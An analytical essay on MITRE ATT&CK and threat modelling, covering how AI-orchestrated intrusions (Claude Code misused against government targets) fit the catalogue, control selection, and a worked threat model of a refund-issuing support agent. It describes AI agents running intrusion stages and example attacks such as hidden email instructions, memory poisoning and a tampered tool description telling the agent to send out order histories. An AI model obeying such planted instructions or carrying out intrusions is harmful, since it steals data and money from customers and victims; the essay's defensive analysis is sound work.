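Every action in the campaign has an ATT&CK label. Anthropic was worried because Claude used the result of one action to choose the next. In a conventional intrusion, a skilled person has to study the scan, pick a weakness and decide where to try the stolen logins. ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI agent that does this work. MITRE's heat-map file for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, gives each listed technique a score of 1 and the same shade of blue, and doesn't show the order of the techniques or the connections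 between them.

Two of MITRE's labels come close. Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) covers the attackers' access to Claude Code, but it would apply equally well if they had only wanted help translating a phishing email. MITRE uses Compromise Infrastructure: Server (T1584.004) for the servers that the attackers used to coordinate several tools at once and keep track of the campaign between sessions, which were a large part of what made the operation autonomous. That label normally means taking over somebody else's server, so an analyst who saw only the label might start looking for a hijacked machine.

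The two lists also differ on lateral movement. Guru and colleagues name two techniques for moving between computers, Remote Services: SSH and Exploitation of Remote Services. MITRE lists neither, nor any other technique from the Lateral Movement column, although its description of the campaign mentions lateral movement. MITRE labelled the use of stolen logins on internal systems as Valid Accounts, which ATT&CK places under other tactics. A team that followed Anthropic's results and searched MITRE's campaigns for lateral-movement labels would therefore miss the highest-scoring attacker in Anthropic's data.

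This does not prove that either organisation made a mistake. MITRE worked from published reports, whereas Anthropic had its own records, and they used different versions of the catalogue.

The score of 100 is weaker evidence about orchestration than Guru and colleagues suggest. A state-sponsored group that broke into government systems would have scored highly for threat and impact even if its members had typed every command themselves. The campaign shows that a dangerous attacker can use an unremarkable number of techniques. Measuring how much of the danger came from the agent would require comparing attacks by similar groups on similar targets, with and without agents.

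### Does orchestration belong in the matrix?

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics and cover autonomous behaviour and decision-making. Anthropic says it is discussing this with MITRE. An identifier would let analysts search for campaigns that agents had run and count them from year to year, and it would give MITRE a place to put advice on detecting them.

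However, orchestration does not fit ATT&CK's definition of a technique very well. Linking the stages of an attack serves all of the attacker's aims, so MITRE would have to put it in every column or none. Human teams link stages too, and ATT&CK has never had a label for doing that well. According to Hermes Codex's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 analysis*, MITRE's position is that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack but not the attacker's aims. Positive Technologies gives a similar account. On this view, a scan is the same technique whether a person or a model starts it.

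Analysts would also have trouble finding evidence that the label applied. Anthropic could watch Claude choose the next action because Claude runs on Anthropic's systems, but the victim sees only commands arriving on a network. Very fast commands might suggest an agent, though an ordinary script can also be fast. Analysts would depend on AI companies to tell them when the label applied. If attackers ran a model on their own computers, analysts would often have to guess.

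Describing the sequence of an attacker's actions avoids some of these problems. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains Attack Flow, a format for recording which actions led to which others. The center's *2025 Impact Report* includes Attack Flow's third version among the year's projects. The GTG-1002 table above is a crude version of the same idea, as are the graphs that Shen and colleagues drew to check whether products had recorded a connected attack.

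But the order of actions alone would not have distinguished GTG-1002 from a skilled human team that did the same things over several weeks. The record also needs to include the time between actions and, where known, whether a person or a model chose the next one. One agent might ask permission before entering each new computer, while another picks its own targets and continues without asking. A single "AI orchestration" label would not distinguish between them. A sequence with these details would show where a person could have intervened, and it could still describe attacks by agents with no human attacker behind them.

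The timing of an attacker's actions is useful to defenders. A director at Cribl, which sells software for managing security data, makes this point about Anthropic's study in a TechRadar opinion article, *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*. He describes somebody who lists the accounts on a system, obtains a password, moves to another computer and gathers data there, all in a short time. Administrators may also do each of these things, but over a normal week. The argument is sound, although Cribl has a commercial interest in persuading companies to analyse more data.

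Sequences are harder to produce than technique labels, because someone has to work out how each action depended on the others, and public reports often leave out when each action happened. Labelling 832 accounts with techniques was practical, but reconstructing a full sequence for each would take much longer, and Anthropic probably did not have the evidence for many of them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep technique labels for large comparisons and reconstruct sequences for the most serious cases.

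### What MITRE added in v20

MITRE released ATT&CK v20 in October 2026, four months after the study. It describes some of the new Enterprise techniques as "AI-focused" and others as "AI-enabled". Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions, not all of them about AI. In *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, published on a Japanese security site, 三村 (2026) highlights prompt injection, data exfiltration through AI agents, and the theft of passwords that let a single application skip multi-factor authentication.

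The first two join several AI-related entries that ATT&CK already had.

| Entry | In ATT&CK by | What it covers | Whose AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | v19 | Getting access to an AI tool | The attacker's |
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | v19 | Asking public AI services for help with research and planning | A public service |
| Generate Content (T1683) | v19 | Producing text, sound or images for an attack | The attacker's |
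| Prompt injection | v20 | Making a model follow an attacker's instructions | Usually the victim's |
| Removal of data through AI agents | v20 | Getting data out with an agent's help | Usually the victim's |

The two v20 entries will help teams that have to protect their own AI systems, and they bring ATT&CK closer to ATLAS's agent techniques. Anthropic had asked for a label for how an attacker-controlled agent joins one stage of an attack to the next, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. None of the five entries in the table covers that.

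MITRE also added a campaign entry for what it calls an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The Israeli company Gambit Security first reported the breach in February 2026. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*, Gambit found that a small group had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attackers' roughly 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands, and Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity.

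Claude did most of the work inside the agencies' networks. The attackers then used their own program to pass stolen data from 305 servers through OpenAI's model, and gave the resulting 2,597 reports back to Claude. A list of techniques could record the intrusion and the theft, but not how the results of one stage guided the next.

Some of the agencies dispute the breach. The Los Angeles Times article *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026) reports that the tax authority checked its access logs and found no evidence of one. The electoral institute had not identified any unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Anthropic confirmed that it had stopped the activity and banned the accounts. This is good evidence that somebody misused Claude, but it does not establish which agencies lost data.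 A campaign's inclusion in ATT&CK does not mean that the victims have confirmed it.

A campaign entry partly fills the gap, because MITRE can explain in prose what the AI did. Readers of both entries can see that MITRE considers one campaign AI-orchestrated and the other AI-assisted. Software that compares the campaigns' technique identifiers cannot make that distinction, and most teams rely on software to compare large numbers of incidents.

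The distinction became more urgent soon after v20 came out, and the case for recording orchestration no longer depends on one campaign and one company's score. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published with the security company Mandiant at the end of October, warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using agentic offensive frameworks, ready-made systems that let AI agents carry out many stages of an attack. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that by November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to numerous incidents involving such systems at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

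For now, these frameworks tend to favour speed over stealth, and CISA advises organisations to improve their detection of automated intrusions, for example by looking for high-volume bursts of activity. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert may arrive within seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. A team could have a working detection rule for every action in the GTG-1002 table and still lose its data if the agent finished before anyone responded. Its incident report should therefore give the time of each action next to its ATT&CK label, and the time of the first response.

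## Choosing controls from a technique mapping

If an attack can finish before anyone answers the alert, an organisation has more reason to spend money on prevention. It then has to choose among hundreds of possible controls, and threat-informed defence means basing that choice on what attackers actually do. A team lists the techniques that worry it, uses a published mapping to find controls that work against them, and starts with the ones that seem to help most.

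### From a technique to a control

One of MITRE's mappings links ATT&CK to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US government departments generally follow. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* uses ATT&CK's own mitigations as the bridge between the two. Its worked example is the theft of passwords from LSASS, the Windows login process:

1. An analyst reads the ATT&CK mitigation Credential Access Protection (M1043), a broad class of measures that keep attackers away from passwords.
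2. The analyst studies each technique the mitigation applies to, including the sub-technique LSASS Memory (T1003.001).
3. The analyst looks through NIST's catalogue for controls that suit both the mitigation and the technique.
4. After a further review, the analyst records the links.

LSASS Memory maps to six controls. Two limit access and information flow, two cover system configuration, and the other two are vulnerability scanning and system monitoring. The parent technique, OS Credential Dumping, maps to the same six, although Picus found defences far weaker against credential theft from the registry than from LSASS.

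A link means that a control "may prevent successful execution" of the technique. The method doesn't rate effectiveness, so monitoring a computer and scanning it for vulnerabilities get the same kind of link as a setting that blocks access to the passwords in its memory. Monitoring does not by itself stop anyone from copying those passwords, and a scan only finds weaknesses that somebody then has to fix.

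Analysts at the Center and its partner organisations decide whether a control "mitigates" a technique. MITRE made the first NIST mappings with the security-testing company AttackIQ, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes its own list of controls. In January, MITRE (2026) released a similar mapping for cloud services, made with two banks, two security vendors and the Cloud Security Alliance, which wrote the controls. The analysts rely mostly on written descriptions of attacks, mitigations and controls. The method does not require anyone to attack a computer with the control switched on and again with it off.

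Such expert judgement is still useful, especially when outsiders can inspect it. Bergeron (2026), in *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK*, invites readers to review both the cloud mappings and the method. But there is a lot to check. Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls* reports more than 6,300 links in the first NIST release, and quotes Jon Baker, then the Center's research director, calling mappings "often error prone and difficult to maintain".

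The mappings also go out of date when ATT&CK is updated, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense acknowledges in *Best Defense Is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (2024). Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, planned to update them to ATT&CK v18 this year with the help of AI. ATT&CK has changed again since v18, so a team should check which version its mapping uses before looking up a technique.

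Sundar's plan also included a mapping to the CIS Controls, a prioritised list of safeguards. The Center now lists this project as *CIS Controls for Threat Mitigations*. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) had already tried something similar in its *CIS Community Defense Model v1.0 for CIS Controls v7.1*. That model began with five types of attack, including ransomware and insider misuse, and identified the techniques each attack needed. It then used ATT&CK's mitigations to judge which safeguards would help. Starting from whole attacks is sensible because a company wants to stop attacks such as ransomware rather than fill a column of the matrix.

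However, Security Magazine's *Center for Internet Security (CIS) releases new Community Defense Model for cybersecurity* reported the result as a percentage, stating that the CIS Controls mitigate about 83% of ATT&CK's techniques. This figure again measures technique coverage, this time by safeguards rather than detection rules.

### Controls for AI systems

ATLAS includes mitigations, such as limiting how many queries a user can send to a model, which makes the model harder to copy. A government department also has to connect such advice to the NIST controls it already uses. *SAFE-AI*, written for MITRE by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), makes this connection. It identifies 100 NIST controls that AI may affect and provides questions about them for security assessors to ask.

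SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform, the models and the data. For each threat, it lists controls by element and describes the risk that would remain. The table shows three of these threats.

| Threat in SAFE-AI | Some of the controls listed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of models: an attacker destroys or corrupts a model | Access enforcement, least privilege, removal of unneeded functions | Insiders with legitimate access; damage that nobody notices |
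| Data poisoning | Input validation, system monitoring, protection of data in transit | The data used as a reference for checking may itself be unrepresentative |
| Model poisoning | Supply-chain controls only | Insiders; methods of attack that nobody knows about yet |

The last column improves on the NIST mapping because it shows a buyer what the controls will not do. Access limits, for example, cannot stop an employee who needs access for her job from corrupting the model.

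The lists of controls are less dependable. Kressel and colleagues link both data poisoning and model poisoning to one ATLAS technique, Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), but the row for data poisoning has six controls and the row for model poisoning has only one. The text beside that control also recommends restricting access to models and testing them continually, so a team can do more than apply that one control. A team that fed only the control identifiers into its planning software would miss this advice.

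Choosing controls is even harder when a company buys a model from a cloud provider. SAFE-AI notes that the provider may carry out part of a control and the customer the rest, and that the two have to establish who does what. Otherwise, a company could count a control as present because the provider limits access to the model, even though the company's own staff share one password for the service.

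SAFE-AI dates from April 2025, before MITRE added most of the agent techniques to ATLAS. ATLAS also lacks figures for how often each technique occurs. Its maturity ratings help somewhat by showing whether an attack has happened, but a technique that one attacker used once can have the same rating as one that criminals use every day.

### Two controls out of four

Suppose a manufacturer is worried about five ATT&CK techniques and can afford two of four equally priced controls. The figures are illustrative, and the links between controls and techniques are simplified. Each percentage is the share of the loss from a technique that a control would prevent.

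| Technique | Uses per 100 attacks | Loss each time | Staff training | Blocking software on computers | Faster patching | Offline backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 25 | $20,000 | 20% | – | – | – |
| Valid Accounts (stolen logins) | 30 | $50,000 | 10% | – | – | – |
| OS Credential Dumping | 15 | $50,000 | – | 40% | – | – |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | 40 | $100,000 | – | – | 50% | – |
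| Data Encrypted for Impact (ransomware) | 15 | $1,000,000 | – | 30% | – | 70% |

The company can compare the six possible pairs by counting the techniques each pair covers, adding up how often those techniques occur, or estimating the loss each pair would prevent.

| Pair | Techniques covered | Uses covered per 100 attacks | Loss prevented per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and blocking software | **4** | 85 | $5.05 million |
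| Training and patching | 3 | **95** | $2.25 million |
| Training and backups | 3 | 70 | $10.75 million |
| Blocking software and patching | 3 | 70 | $6.80 million |
| Blocking software and backups | 2 | 30 | $12.15 million |
| Patching and backups | 2 | 55 | **$12.50 million** |

Each method leads to a different pair of controls. Counting the techniques covered favors training and blocking software. Weighting the techniques by frequency replaces the blocking software with patching, because attackers exploit internet-facing applications so often. But training and patching prevent the least loss of the six possible pairs. Patching and backups prevent the most, although they cover only two techniques. Backups save $10.5 million (15 × $1,000,000 × 70%), and patching saves $2 million.

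The runner-up, blocking software and backups, shows why overlap between controls matters. Both reduce the loss from ransomware. The software prevents 30% of it and the backups prevent 70% of the rest, so together they prevent 79%. If the company valued the two separately and added the results, it would count some of that loss twice, get $15.3 million, and choose this pair.

The margin between the top two pairs is small. If backups prevented 60% of the loss instead of 70%, blocking software and backups would be the better pair by $100,000. A technique mapping includes none of the numbers needed for this comparison, and a real company would have to guess at several of them. The table also undervalues training and patching, because they can prevent encryption by keeping the attacker out of the network.

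### The case for following attackers' habits

No organisation can defend equally well against more than 200 techniques, so each has to choose priorities. Records of real attacks are likely to be a better guide than news coverage or vendor presentations, particularly if attackers rely on only a few techniques.

The largest body of evidence here comes from the Sightings Ecosystem, a project that pools records of ATT&CK techniques from security companies, a bank, a hospital group and others. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results* covers about 1.6 million sightings between August 2021 and September 2023. Fifteen of the 201 techniques in ATT&CK at the time accounted for 82% of them. In the previous, smaller dataset, the top 15 accounted for 90%.

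Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues more broadly that past attacks are a good guide to future ones. Attackers have mostly used the same small set of techniques for years, he says, even as the names of the threats and the headlines have changed. His argument appears in a talk abstract in *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, the programme of MITRE's October 2025 conference. The abstract gives no figures, but Red Canary monitors customers' networks and is in a good position to know.

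If Donohue is right, controls against common techniques should also work against groups that nobody has identified yet. These controls do not have to stop every technique, because an intruder who cannot steal a password may never reach the files he wants to encrypt.

### Sightings depend on sensors

The 82% figure is a share of sightings, not of attacks. An intruder may run hundreds of commands before encrypting anything, and each command could produce a record. Techniques that leave many traces will therefore rank near the top even if they do little damage by themselves.

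According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction* to the data, software generated most of the records and nobody checked them by hand, so an unknown number are false alarms. If an attacker uses a stolen account to run PowerShell, one analyst might record the technique as PowerShell and another as Valid Accounts. The Center also warns that changes in the data over time may reflect what defenders have learned to detect more than changes in attackers' behavior.

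This warning matters because the ranking changed substantially. Seven of the techniques in the earlier top 15 were missing from the later one, including Scheduled Task/Job, which had been first. Attackers may have lost interest in scheduled tasks, which would make past frequency a poor guide to future attacks. The drop may instead reflect a change in the contributors and their software, in which case the data didn't reliably measure how often attackers used each technique. Either way, the earlier ranking would have been a poor basis for spending most of a company's budget on scheduled tasks.

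Technique rankings vary by source. The Cyentia Institute's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) compared 22 public sources of ATT&CK statistics. More than a third of the 193 techniques in ATT&CK v12 appeared in none of them, and fewer than a quarter appeared in at least five. Managed security services and incident responders reported two to three times as many techniques as other kinds of source, probably because they reconstruct whole attacks.

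| | Sightings data | Cyentia's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Three most frequent techniques | Command and Scripting Interpreter; Obfuscated Files or Information; Ingress Tool Transfer | Account Discovery; Command and Scripting Interpreter; System Owner/User Discovery |
| Valid Accounts | Not in the top 15 | Among the two most frequent ways in |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | Not in the top 15 | Among the two most frequent ways in |

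The last two rows could change what a company buys. A company using the Sightings ranking would see little reason to buy faster patching or better login protection, while one using Cyentia's would probably put both near the top of its list. Phishing is also missing from the Sightings top 15.

Frequency is still useful even though the lists disagree. Command and Scripting Interpreter is near the top of both, so a company can be fairly confident that it matters. Where the lists differ, the company should consider what each source was able to observe. Cyentia found that Drive-by Compromise, in which someone picks up malware by visiting a website, made the top ten only among incident responders, perhaps because tracing the malware back to the site takes an investigation.

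### When attackers change their methods

Frequency also depends on the defences that already exist. Few malicious emails reach the staff of a company with a good spam filter. If the company cancelled the filter because malicious email seemed rare, its staff would soon receive more of it. The same applies to any technique that is rare because a common control works.

Attackers can also change how they carry out a technique. At the conference where Donohue spoke, his colleague Stef Rand described "paste and run", in which a web page, often a fake CAPTCHA, gets the visitor to copy a command and run it. The method was first reported in March 2024, and within about a year and a half it had become one of the most successful ways to get malware running. ATT&CK files it under User Execution, which was already sixth in the Sightings ranking. Almost nothing had changed at the level of techniques, so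 Donohue's claim still holds. But a company that had addressed User Execution only by blocking dangerous email attachments would have had no protection against the new method.

A company can therefore reasonably use techniques to decide which problems to work on, but it needs to know the procedures to decide which product solves them. Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group similarly argued at the conference that vague descriptions of procedures make it hard to check whether controls work.

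Supporters of threat-informed defence can reply that forcing attackers to change methods is useful because new methods take time and skill. How much time and skill depends on the control. An attacker can easily get around a block on a program's name by renaming the program, but removing the rights the program needs forces the attacker to find another account, which is harder.

Newer evidence suggests that the mix of techniques is changing too. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that Picus analysed more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025 and found 38% less use of Data Encrypted for Impact. The dominant technique was Process Injection, a way of hiding inside a legitimate program, which was already eighth in the older Sightings ranking. These counts come from malware files, so they cannot show whether companies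 lost less money to ransomware.

If ransomware fell by 38% in the manufacturer's example, from 15 to about nine cases per 100 attacks, patching and backups would still prevent the most loss, roughly $8.5 million. Ransomware would remain the priority despite being less common because each attack is expensive.

Sundar describes a project, due this year, to replace the Center's earlier ranking of top techniques. It will combine how common a technique is with how much defenders can do about it, and let each organisation adjust the result to its own situation. That should help with the differences between sources, but the manufacturer would still have to add its own estimate of losses.

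### Backups, privileges and the ranking of controls

The Sightings project also ranks controls. It looks up the top 15 techniques in the NIST mapping and lists the ten controls linked to them most often. *Key Results* calls these the "most effective" controls, but the NIST mapping does not rate effectiveness, so the ranking shows only which controls are linked to many common techniques.

Least Privilege came sixth in the ranking, so the method does find simple measures, such as taking away administrator rights that an employee does not need. The ranking does not show which rights a company should remove, though, and most of the benefit depends on that choice. One forgotten account with control over every server may matter more than a hundred ordinary accounts with slightly too much access.

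Controls also depend on each other. Account Management, which includes keeping track of who has which account, ranked tenth. If a company bought tools for Least Privilege but put off Account Management because of its lower rank, it would be unable to remove rights from accounts it did not know existed.

Backups are a better example of a valuable control that ranks low when mappings are counted. They belong to NIST's Contingency Planning family. One version of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping had 4,191 links, of which 1,075 went to Access Control and only 60 to Contingency Planning. No Contingency Planning control is in the Sightings top ten, even though Data Encrypted for Impact is among the 15 techniques. Backups do very little against most techniques, but after a ransomware attack they may determine whether the company can keep operating.

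The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* presents the list of defences more modestly, as a starting point, and tells organisations to test their own controls against the top 15 techniques. This is good advice, and such tests would expose some of the errors that counting links misses.

### Fewer breaches?

None of this evidence shows that organisations have fewer or smaller breaches when they choose controls from a technique mapping. The NIST mapping records expert judgements and the Sightings data record sensor observations, but neither tracks what happens to organisations after they choose their controls. In *Bridging the Gap Between Cloud Security Controls and Adversary Behaviors*, the Cloud Security Alliance says it undertook its project with MITRE partly because there was no systematic way to state how much risk a control reduces. A mapping makes it easier to ask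 how much a control reduces the risk from a particular attack, but someone still has to measure the reduction.

Insurers could help test whether using ATT&CK to choose controls reduces losses, because they ask customers about their controls and later see the claims. Smaller claims from customers with offline backups would be evidence for backups, whether the customers bought them because of ATT&CK or because an auditor insisted. To test the method of choosing, an insurer would also have to record how each customer set its priorities. It would need to compare customers with similar budgets, because companies that use ATT&CK to plan their spending probably have larger security teams, which might have kept losses down anyway.

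Before a company buys software to block credential dumping, it can try several ways of stealing passwords on a test computer, first without the software and then with it. The test could show, for example, that the software stops theft from LSASS but not from the registry, a detail that the link in the mapping doesn't provide.

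## Threat modelling an AI agent before release

A company can test its controls only against attacks that somebody has thought of. Threat modelling is how it tries to think of them before releasing a new system.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* organises the work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) presents almost the same questions as a common language for a whole business.

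The questions don't specify how a team should find out what can go wrong. Engineers can start with a catalogue of attacks and ask which apply to their system, or start with the system and ask how each part could fail. The two approaches can produce different results, as an invented example shows.

### A support agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchenware is about to release an AI agent to answer customers' emails. The agent reads each email and its attachments, looks up orders in the shop's database and writes a reply. It can refund up to $100 per claim through a payment service, and it passes larger claims to staff. It also saves notes about customers for later conversations. It reaches the database and the payment service through tools the shop bought from an outside supplier. Customers who report that something worth less than $100 arrived broken get their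 money back without returning it.

The engineers start by reading through ATLAS and ATT&CK and asking whether each technique would work against the agent. *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar process. A team takes broad categories from a list of threats, uses ATT&CK and incident reports to turn them into concrete scenarios, and then asks colleagues whether the scenarios are relevant to the organisation.

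The shop's engineers end up with a list that includes these six threats:

| Technique | Catalogue | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | ATLAS | Hidden text in an email tells the agent to refund the sender's last five orders |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | ATLAS | An email gets the agent to save a note saying that this customer never has to give a reason for a refund |
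| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | ATLAS | An email gets the agent to send out another customer's order history |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | ATLAS | An attacker tampers with the supplier's tools |
| Valid Accounts | ATT&CK | An attacker uses an employee's stolen password to raise the refund limit |
| Financial Theft | ATT&CK | An attacker has refunds paid to his own card |

The supply-chain entry is the most valuable to these engineers because they had not thought of their own tools as a way for an attacker to get in. An agent learns what a tool does from the tool's written description. An attacker who has tampered with the supplier's software could add a line to the refund tool's description telling the agent to email the customer's order history to an outside address before every refund. An engineer would probably regard the description as documentation, but it is part of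 the model's input, and the model may follow the added instruction.

Starting with a catalogue such as ATLAS is useful because engineers at a small company are unlikely to think of a poisoned-tool attack on their own. In ATLAS, they can read how similar attacks worked elsewhere, check whether a real attacker has used the technique, and give a security team a name for the threat that it can look up.

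### Fifteen air-traffic professionals

Labunets and colleagues tested whether catalogues help people analyse a system they have not seen before. They recruited 15 professionals from Italian air-traffic companies and gave them a plan for a remotely operated control tower, where controllers manage an airport from elsewhere using cameras and other sensors. Everyone received the same training and list of things to protect, and ten people also got a catalogue of threats and controls. Over two days, each person worked alone to identify threats and choose controls.

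Independent experts then scored the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A 2 meant that the threats or controls were not specific to the remote tower, and a 4 meant that they were.

| Group | People | Average mark for threats | Average mark for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| No security knowledge, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

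Among people who knew about security, those with a catalogue did much better than those without one. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on only nine people, and the experts who marked the work agreed with each other only moderately.

The result for the last group is more disputed. *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reported that people without security expertise who had a catalogue produced threats and controls of the same quality as security experts without one. The 2023 paper, which seems to reanalyse the same experiment, does not confirm this. Labunets and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but could not show that they were within 0.7 marks of each other, their standard for calling them equal. With six people in one group and five in the other, the experiment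 was too small to settle the question. Both groups also averaged below 3, so neither did well, even if they were equal.

The shop should therefore not expect ATLAS to replace a security specialist. It may be most useful to people who can already tell which entries matter. One participant who had no catalogue watched colleagues use the larger of the experiment's two catalogues, which had 621 threats and ran to about 2,500 pages. The participant said these colleagues got lost in it and kept coming back with the same two or three items. ATT&CK and ATLAS are easier to search, but together they also contain hundreds of entries.

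The marks measured quality, not completeness. Someone could earn a 4 with a few specific, realistic threats and still miss the one that would do the most harm. The experiment therefore supports using a catalogue but does not show that one is enough.

### Starting from the system

In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack recommends beginning with what the team is building. He argues that starting from the architecture lets people concentrate on the systems that matter most, rather than respond to "random" issues from penetration tests or compliance checks.

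STRIDE, a popular threat-modelling technique from Microsoft, is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain that a team first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and writes down its security assumptions. The diagram shows four kinds of element: outside people or systems, running programs, data stores, and the flows between them. The team then asks which kinds of threat apply to each element. A running program can suffer all six. A data store or flow can suffer tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For an outside person or system, the team considers spoofing and repudiation.

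For the refund agent, the six kinds might look like this:

| Kind of threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody pretends to be another person or program | A stranger forges a customer's email address and asks for a refund |
| Tampering | Somebody changes data or software without permission | A former employee edits the refund policy that the agent reads |
| Repudiation | Somebody can deny having done something | A customer says she never cancelled an order, and the shop has kept only the agent's summary of her email |
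| Information disclosure | Somebody obtains private information | The agent puts one customer's address in a reply to another |
| Denial of service | Somebody makes the system unavailable | Thousands of long emails use up the shop's daily budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Somebody gains powers they should not have | An email persuades the agent to approve a $900 refund |

STRIDE is a method for finding ways somebody could misuse the system, so it can miss failures that involve no misuse. To find those, the engineers also have to look at what the agent is allowed to do, what the shop could lose and what they have taken for granted. They write down four assumptions and ask what would happen if each were false.

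| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The sender's address shows who the customer is | The agent discusses an order with a stranger |
| Customers are honest about broken goods | The shop pays for goods that customers keep |
| The payment service confirms every refund | The agent may pay the same refund twice |
| The refund policy is up to date | The agent applies last year's rules to every customer |

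Examining the assumption about honesty reveals the most expensive flaw. A customer orders ten $60 pans over two months and reports each one broken. Every claim is below the $100 limit, and no rule adds the claims together, so she receives $600 and keeps the pans. She uses her own name, her own account and the refund policy as written, though a member of staff might have recognised her name by the fourth email.

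The assumption about the payment service leads to a failure without any dishonesty. The agent issues an $80 refund and the payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again and the customer receives $160. If the payment service is unreliable for an afternoon, this could happen hundreds of times before anybody notices.

### Comparing the two lists

| Threat | Found from the catalogues | Found from the system |
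|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email | Yes | Yes |
| False notes in the agent's memory | Yes | Yes |
| A poisoned tool | Yes | No |
| Repeated false claims by a genuine customer | No | Yes |
| Double refunds after a lost confirmation | No | Yes |

The engineers missed the poisoned tool because their system diagram showed the supplier's tools as arrows from the agent to the database and the payment service. The arrows led them to ask whether someone could read or change the data in transit, but not who had written the tool's description. If they had drawn the tools as separate programs, applying STRIDE would have led them to consider tampering with each one.

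The engineers missed the false claims when they used the catalogues, although ATT&CK has an entry for Financial Theft. An analyst could reasonably file the ten pans there afterwards. But the engineers could not have learned from the entry that their $100 limit applied to each claim separately, because that is a fact about their shop. The double refund would not fit even afterwards, since both catalogues describe what an adversary does.

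Another team might have found all five threats from either starting point. The example shows how a team using either method can miss a threat. Measuring how often this happens would require experiments.

### Two-thirds of the list

Scandariato and colleagues measured this for STRIDE by observing 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a system for a newspaper publisher to produce and sell digital editions. The teams had three lectures, a four-hour laboratory session and about ten days to finish their reports. They also had Microsoft's 12 threat trees, which are branching checklists of specific threats to consider for each part of a diagram.

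On average, a team found 21 applicable threats, missed 39 and reported about five that were wrong. Average precision (the share of reported threats that were correct) was 81%, but average recall (the share of applicable threats found) was only 36%. One team found 53 threats and missed two, though it also reported the most incorrect ones. Without that team, average recall falls to 29%. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access rules. Their precision was 76% and their recall was 31%.

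The students rated the first two steps of the method easy and the others of normal difficulty. Scandariato and colleagues got the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more.

These teams had a checklist and still missed about two-thirds of what applied. A company that says it "used ATLAS" may likewise have considered only some of the entries. Professionals would probably do better than students new to the method, but many engineers who build AI agents are also new to threat modelling.

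The scoring also can't reveal threats missing from the checklist itself, which are the omissions that matter most to the shop. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched an item in Microsoft's trees, applied to the system and was realistic. A team that thought of a realistic threat missing from the trees would have lost marks for it. The 36% therefore measures only how well the students used the checklist.

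The third year produced some evidence in favour of checklists. The four teams wrote requirements for logins and access rights before they used STRIDE, and again afterwards. The first time, all four assumed that a login existed, although their instructions told them to deal with it. The second time, they asked for strong passwords, sessions that expired, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. STRIDE may not account for all of the improvement, because the teams had also spent much longer thinking about the system by then, and no other teams did the same work without STRIDE. Still, people plausibly skip whatever seems too obvious to discuss, and a checklist can remind them of it.

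### The missing branches of a fault tree

People are also bad at noticing what somebody else has left out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main causes, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh category for all other problems. Some people saw a version with three of the six causes removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each category.

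*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for a version of the diagram without the starting system, the ignition and mischief. People who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to those three causes and 7.8% to "other", so people who saw the short version should have put about 47% under "other". They put only about twice 7.8% there, and attributed much of the rest to the causes they could see. In a second study, people who saw a short version also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

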